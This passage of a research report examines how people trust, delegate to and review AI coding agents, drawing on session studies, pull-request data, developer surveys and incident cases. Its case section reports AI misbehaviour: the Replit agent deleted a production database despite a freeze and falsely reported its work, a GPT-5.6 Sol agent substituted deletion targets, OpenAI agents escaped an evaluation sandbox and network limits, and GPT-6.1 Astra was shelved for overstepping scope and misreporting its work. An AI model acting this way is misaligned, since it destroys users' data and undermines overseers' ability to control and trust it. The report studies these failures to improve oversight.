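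Users may also reject a plan that contains no error. A plan can be workable and still not be what the user wanted, and she may reject it just to ask for a change. People seem to keep this kind of decision for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

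The same study gives some evidence that people who delegate more also supervise well. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-level scale. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work and the users, but after controlling for these, each step up the scale still came with about 9% more actions, or roughly 41% from bottom to top.

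Novices reached "verified success", as defined in the study, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, while 5–7% of other users did. Knowing the subject probably helps people direct an agent, though deep expertise added little beyond a working knowledge.

The measures of expertise and success overlap, however. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success was that tests passed, so a user who asked for tests could score higher on both. The gap is smaller on the looser measure of at least partial success, at 77% for novices and 91–92% for the others. Anthropic also didn't observe what happened after a session, such as whether anyone used the code.

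### Does review keep pace with output?

People can catch an agent's mistakes after it finishes, as well as while they watch it work. In most software companies, a developer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a business software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

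| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

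People kept reviewing pull requests. If the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same period, the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The second number grew faster because a larger share of a much larger total went without review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a typical one took more reading.

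Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Human review became less common for the company's code as a whole.

Reviewing less is a mistake only if the harm from missed faults outweighs the effort saved. He and colleagues looked for signs of such harm and found that the share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed about the same. After merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

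That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the unreviewed changes were sound. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. The paper estimates that bug fixes grew by 2.6 times and pull requests overall by 1.8 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Their measures also miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may, however, have caught many of the faults that people would have found.

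The company gave staff unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers. Its target also counted merged work, not review quality. Staff who approve changes without comment may therefore have little to gain from reading them more closely, however much they doubt the code, as in the model of workers and institutions described earlier.

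### What developers say about trust and checking

Surveys can record doubts that don't appear in usage data. Most of the recent ones come from companies that sell tools or services to developers. The results below come directly from Temporal (2026) and from news reports about four other surveys: ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* and IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

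| Sponsor and its business | Who answered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar (code review) | Developers | 96% don't fully trust AI code to work correctly, and only 48% always check it before committing it |
| Temporal (software for running agents) | Over 550 engineers and managers in the US and UK | 85.5% trust agents' output "at least somewhat", and 41.1% run into problems with agents daily or more |
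| Stack Overflow (questions and answers for programmers) | 30,903 people in 169 countries | Almost half trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% trust it for important decisions |
| Splunk (system monitoring) | 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries | 62% often rely on agents to diagnose failures, and over half can't measure whether the agents are right |
| JetBrains (programming tools) | 28,945 developers | 58% need more time to review AI output, and 42% need more time to correct or rewrite it |

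Sonar's 96% and Temporal's 85.5% are compatible, because a developer who trusts AI output somewhat but not fully belongs in both groups. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 81.5% of them would have been in both. Sonar, which sells a way to check code, published the figure that makes developers look distrustful, while Temporal, which sells a way to run agents, published one that makes them look trusting. Neither figure is wrong, but a principal who reads only one headline will misjudge how much developers trust AI output.

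Wording matters just as much in surveys about checking. In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers said they always check AI-generated code. ITPro's headline says that nearly half "don't check" it, but those who don't always check could include people who read nine patches out of ten. ITPro also cites an earlier Cloudsmith survey in which 67% said they actively review code before deployment. The difference may come from the word "always", from Cloudsmith's question covering a later stage, or from who answered.

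A developer can also reasonably leave some AI code unchecked without fully trusting it. An engineer who thinks an agent's small fixes work 97% of the time doesn't fully trust them, but given her payoffs, she should merge them unread. Sonar's survey would be evidence of carelessness only if it showed that developers skip checks on work that is likely to fail or would do serious damage if it did. In the same survey, 38% said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, which makes skipping a check more tempting and, for low-risk work, easier to justify.

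Stack Overflow's 2026 survey asked about trust under particular conditions, which is closer to what calibration requires. The gap between almost half and 6.6% suggests that developers consider the task when deciding how far to trust AI. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive as saying that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard". The survey can't support that, because scepticism protects the code only if it leads people to check, and work that is easy to verify may still go unchecked.

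The survey was open from 23 June to 5 August, and Stack Overflow recruited people through its site, blog and mailing list. As Our World in Data notes, frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent developers in general. Comparing years is also difficult. ADTmag (2026) reports that 84% of respondents to the 2025 survey were using or planning to use AI tools in their development process. In the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow asked about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" and had people tick the kinds they used, so the change in the question alone could change the total.

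Splunk's results suggest that many teams cannot tell whether their trust is justified. More than half of respondents could not measure whether agents diagnosed failures correctly, but 58% said they could reliably catch a model inventing an answer. These are different questions, but if everyone answered both, some respondents must have claimed they could catch invented answers even though they could not measure how often diagnoses were right.

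In JetBrains' survey, 60% of developers with one or two years of experience rated AI solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups could be right, since a beginner's code is easier to improve on. But beginners who delegate for that reason may be the least able to spot mistakes in the result.

All of these surveys rely on people's own accounts of their work. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so survey respondents might also misjudge how often they check AI's work. They may overstate it, since most programmers know they are supposed to check. None of the surveys compared the answers with the code or tested whether the unchecked work was sound.

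### Important work and reluctant reliance

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who work with software. The closest evidence on a wider group of users comes from a pilot programme described by Anthropic (2026), in which outside researchers designed their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May. Each research group analysed about 250,000 conversations.

Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. People directed the work in almost three quarters of the conversations, with Claude in a supporting role, and they usually revised its output before using it.

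This doesn't necessarily contradict Stack Overflow's finding that 6.6% of its respondents trust AI for important decisions. The two groups of people are different, and someone can get AI advice on a legal question and still make the decision herself. Adapting the output doesn't prove that someone checked it carefully, since a person can rewrite a paragraph and keep the error in it.

The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic says that a poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The totals also can't show whether the advice was good or whether people acted on it.

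Interviews can reveal why people rely on a system they say they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations about electrical engineering, one from a person and one from an AI. They saw the pairs first without labels, then with correct and swapped labels in varying order. Some explanations were deliberately wrong.

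The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they often avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They expected AI to make mistakes but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student, who said he could check its answers privately, admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." Another distrusted its mathematics but had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

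Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, with trust depending on competence and reliance on social factors. Eight interviews can't establish that, and the researchers relied on what the students said and preferred but didn't record how they studied. The students' answers also fit a simpler explanation, that people compare their options. A less reliable source can be the better choice when the alternative is embarrassing, slow or unavailable, especially if the student can check the answer. In that case, making the AI's confidence more accurate might change which answers a student checks but not how often she uses it. A less intimidating way to ask a teaching assistant might reduce her reliance on AI without changing her opinion of it.

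## Cases in which trust and performance came apart

In each case below, delegated work went wrong badly enough that the people involved reconstructed what had happened. At least one of four things was faulty: the principal's belief about what the agent could or would do, the agent's report of its own work, the evaluation of its performance, or the checking of its output.

### Wrong beliefs about an agent's limits

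Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025, he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent built him a prototype in a few hours, seemed to test its own work, and put the app online when he clicked a button. Within about a week, he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood and expected to spend $8,000 a month on it.

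These were good grounds for trusting the agent with a prototype, but not with live data. Lemkin's team also assumed that the test and live versions of the app had separate databases, but SaaStr later explained that they shared one. Lemkin ordered a freeze on all changes and gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

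According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. Its explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent had already given him several false reports.

A read-only connection protects data even when the agent ignores an instruction to leave it alone. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically and restrict the agent to the test one by default. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had seen the agent break another freeze seconds after he complained that nobody could enforce one.

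A principal can also misjudge how an agent will interpret a permission she gave. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes a case from the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026. A user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted something else. The user presumably thought the permission covered only the three machines. A login that worked only on those machines would have enforced that limit.

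The Decoder also mentions two reports that Sol had irreversibly deleted data on its own. An OpenAI employee responded that he had never seen anything like it. His experience is weak evidence against the reports, because one person is unlikely to see a rare failure. If such a deletion happened in one session out of 10,000, someone who had watched 1,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of never having seen one.

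OpenAI misjudged the limits of its own agents during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to contain them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts that the agents got out, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since spent months examining the incident.

Digital Trends describes a separate incident in which an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

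### Believing an agent's report

The agent told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered because it had destroyed every version of the database. He believed this at first, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data.

Lemkin already had reason to doubt the agent's reports. He had complained that it was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, and that it had lied about the result of a software test. He could easily have checked its claim about recovery, because Replit's introductory documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known what he later learned.

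In this case, the agent falsely reported that the data could not be recovered. If Lemkin had kept believing it, he might have given up data that he could restore in a few steps. The usual advice is to doubt an agent when it claims success, and the tests of false reporting described earlier mostly looked for exaggerated success rather than errors like this one.

According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may not have known that a rollback was possible. Replit has since given it that access, which should make this mistake rarer. But a principal still can't tell from a confident answer whether the agent looked anything up. Before acting on such a claim, they can ask the agent for the documentation page or error message that supports it.

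### Evaluations that missed a change

Trust based on experience can become outdated when a system changes but keeps its name. Anthropic described this happening to Claude in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| Change | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August 2025, with a fix from 4 September | Worse answers, on 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
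| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or syntax errors in code |
| A software fault in how the model chose each token | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Claude Code repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
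| An instruction to keep responses short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse coding |

Users expected the quality they were used to, and Anthropic said it aimed to give them the same quality on every platform. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users repeatedly and others not at all. Two engineers could therefore have disagreed about whether Claude had got worse, even if both had judged their own work with it correctly.

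In both periods, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. In 2025, Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In 2026, neither the company's evaluations nor staff use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The fault that deleted the agent's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

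Small declines are hard to detect. After the complaints in 2026, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop from the instruction to keep responses short. If that means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a test that uses different tasks for each version would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would take fewer. An engineer could detect a collapse in quality from their own records, but not a decline this small.

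The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's tests did detect its effect. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. These measurements may have been correct, but Anthropic was wrong to think that users would prefer this combination. It announced the change inside the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision after further complaints.

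If the engineer had recorded 53 successes in a row by the end of February, enough by the earlier calculation to stop checking, she would have had to start counting again after the change in March. Recording the model, software version and settings with each outcome would show her some of these changes, and rerunning a fixed set of old jobs every week might reveal a large decline that nobody had announced. Neither precaution would catch every change. The 2025 faults affected companies that used Claude through the API, but the 2026 changes did not.

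After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. After the second, it promised broader tests of every change to Claude Code's standard instructions, gradual releases for changes that might lower quality, and wider use of the public version among its staff. The second episode began about six months after the first promises, although in a different part of the system.

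Trust can also stay low after a problem is fixed. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that the first episode had damaged Anthropic's reputation for serving its models reliably. Lower trust in the company's consistency seems reasonable, but a user who still expected August's error rate after the fixes would have underestimated the model.

### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two internal evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. People could reasonably have expected the new model to be at least as honest as GPT-6 Astra, which had given misleading coding reports less often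 than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI shelved the release in late September and plans to investigate what caused the decline.

According to Digital Trends, the same model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. These changes may be related to its overstepping. An agent that pushes past obstacles completes more work, but some of those obstacles are limits on what it is allowed to do.

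Suppose an old model completes 80% of tasks and oversteps on 1%, while a new one completes 88% and oversteps on 3%. If a completed task earns 100 points, an incomplete one earns none and overstepping subtracts 4,000, the old model averages 40 points per task and the new one averages −32. A test that counted only completed tasks would show an improvement. These figures are invented and don't show how large the actual decline was, and none of the three news reports gives OpenAI's actual rates.

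In this case, evidence lowered the principal's trust before any customer relied on the model. The decision went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, which makes its account more credible. But OpenAI was also under scrutiny for its agents' behaviour that summer, so another incident would have been especially damaging. Nobody can now compare the test results with how the model would have behaved in public use.

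### Checks that a policy required

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed documents containing AI hallucinations despite the law firm's written policy that its lawyers must independently verify the output of an AI tool. *From Process to Evidence*, which discusses the June 2026 ruling, reports that the lawyer then had to take training courses on AI tools. In an earlier case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that didn't exist. A public database now lists more than 2,293 incidents of this kind.

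The filings don't show whether the lawyers trusted the tool, because a lawyer who simply ran out of time could have filed the same document. The evidence gave them little reason to trust it. The paper cites one study in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. Both studies tested tools that are now old.

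*From Process to Evidence* connects three of a lawyer's professional duties with research on trust. Understanding a tool's capabilities and limitations corresponds to calibration, and verifying its output in proportion to the task and the tool corresponds to functional specificity. Reviewing the output before filing involves deciding whether to rely on it. The paper measures that decision with the two rates introduced earlier, which are how often the lawyer accepts correct output and how often she catches wrong output.

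Together with the tool's error rate, these two rates determine how much of what she accepts is wrong:

share of accepted output that is wrong = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + a(1 − e)]

Here, e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of wrong output that she catches, and a is the share of correct output that she accepts. If the tool is wrong 25% of the time and she accepts 95% of its correct output but catches only 60% of its errors, about 12% of what she accepts is wrong. If she catches 95% of the errors, that share falls below 2%.

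The share of errors she catches depends on the kind of error. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, but detecting a misstated ruling takes careful reading. If the tool leaves out an important precedent, nothing in the document shows that it is missing.

The paper goes too far in concluding that reviewing a document cannot reveal omissions even in principle, and that the only way to find them is to redo the research. A specialist may notice at once that a leading case is missing, but many people who represent themselves in court would have little chance of noticing. In New York courtrooms where the judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, they have the same duty of review as lawyers.

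The paper describes a test in which Liu and colleagues ran automated checkers on legal briefs with planted errors. The checkers reliably found citations to cases that didn't exist, but they did not reliably find misrepresentations of what real cases said. The checker that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

The paper argues that the firm's policy in *Withers* failed because it told lawyers to verify but not how much verification the tool and task required. More broadly, it argues that legal institutions use training, checklists and signed certificates in place of evidence about how often tools fail. A signed certificate, for example, shows that a review took place but not that it was effective.

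*Withers* is weak support for this argument if the hallucinations were invented citations. Lawyers don't need an error rate to know that the cases they cite in court must exist, and the paper describes citation checking as a defined task with adequate tools. A more likely explanation is that nobody made sure the lawyer checked the citations. In Skitka's flight simulator, telling people that they must verify didn't clearly reduce their errors.

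The argument is stronger for summaries and legal analysis, where a full check can take as long as doing the work. Error rates for each kind of task would help lawyers choose what to check. Such evidence exists for software that sorts large sets of documents by relevance. Courts have accepted that software for over a decade because people can label a sample by hand and measure how many of the relevant documents it finds. Drafted arguments are harder to measure this way because each is different and lawyers may disagree about what is correct.

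### Which failures become public

People investigate cases like these because something failed, and nobody counts the times people delegated work to AI and nothing went wrong. The 2,293 legal incidents would represent about 2.3% of filings prepared with AI if there were 100,000 such filings, but about 0.02% if there were ten million. The total doesn't show which rate is closer, and it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

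Incidents can increase because AI use has grown, even if people are as careful as before. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If the detector was accurate, incidents involving such complaints could have increased about eighteenfold over that period even if people checked them just as well.

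For the same reason, we can't tell from a few well-known failures how often agents do worse in use than in tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite three failures of agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments: the Replit deletion, an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, and illegal business advice from a New York City chatbot. These examples show that such gaps occur, but the news would not have covered an agent that performed as well as its tests predicted.

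Knowing the outcome also makes the principal's decision look worse. If an engineer merges a broken patch unread, a report on the incident would describe the damage but not the time she saved on other patches she merged unread, even if skipping the check was the right choice.

Classifying failures by which link broke also takes judgement, because several links can fail in one case. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion at SaaStr, while reading the documentation would only have shortened the scare that followed. Replit's engineers might therefore call the case a failure of permissions, and a trust researcher might call it a failure to question the agent's report.

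Under-reliance is the hardest failure to find in public records. An engineer who spends a week on work that an agent would have done correctly in an hour has no incident to investigate and may never learn that she lost the time. A lawyer who avoids a research tool may never learn that it would have found the precedent she missed. Collections of incidents will therefore overstate how common over-reliance is relative to under-reliance.
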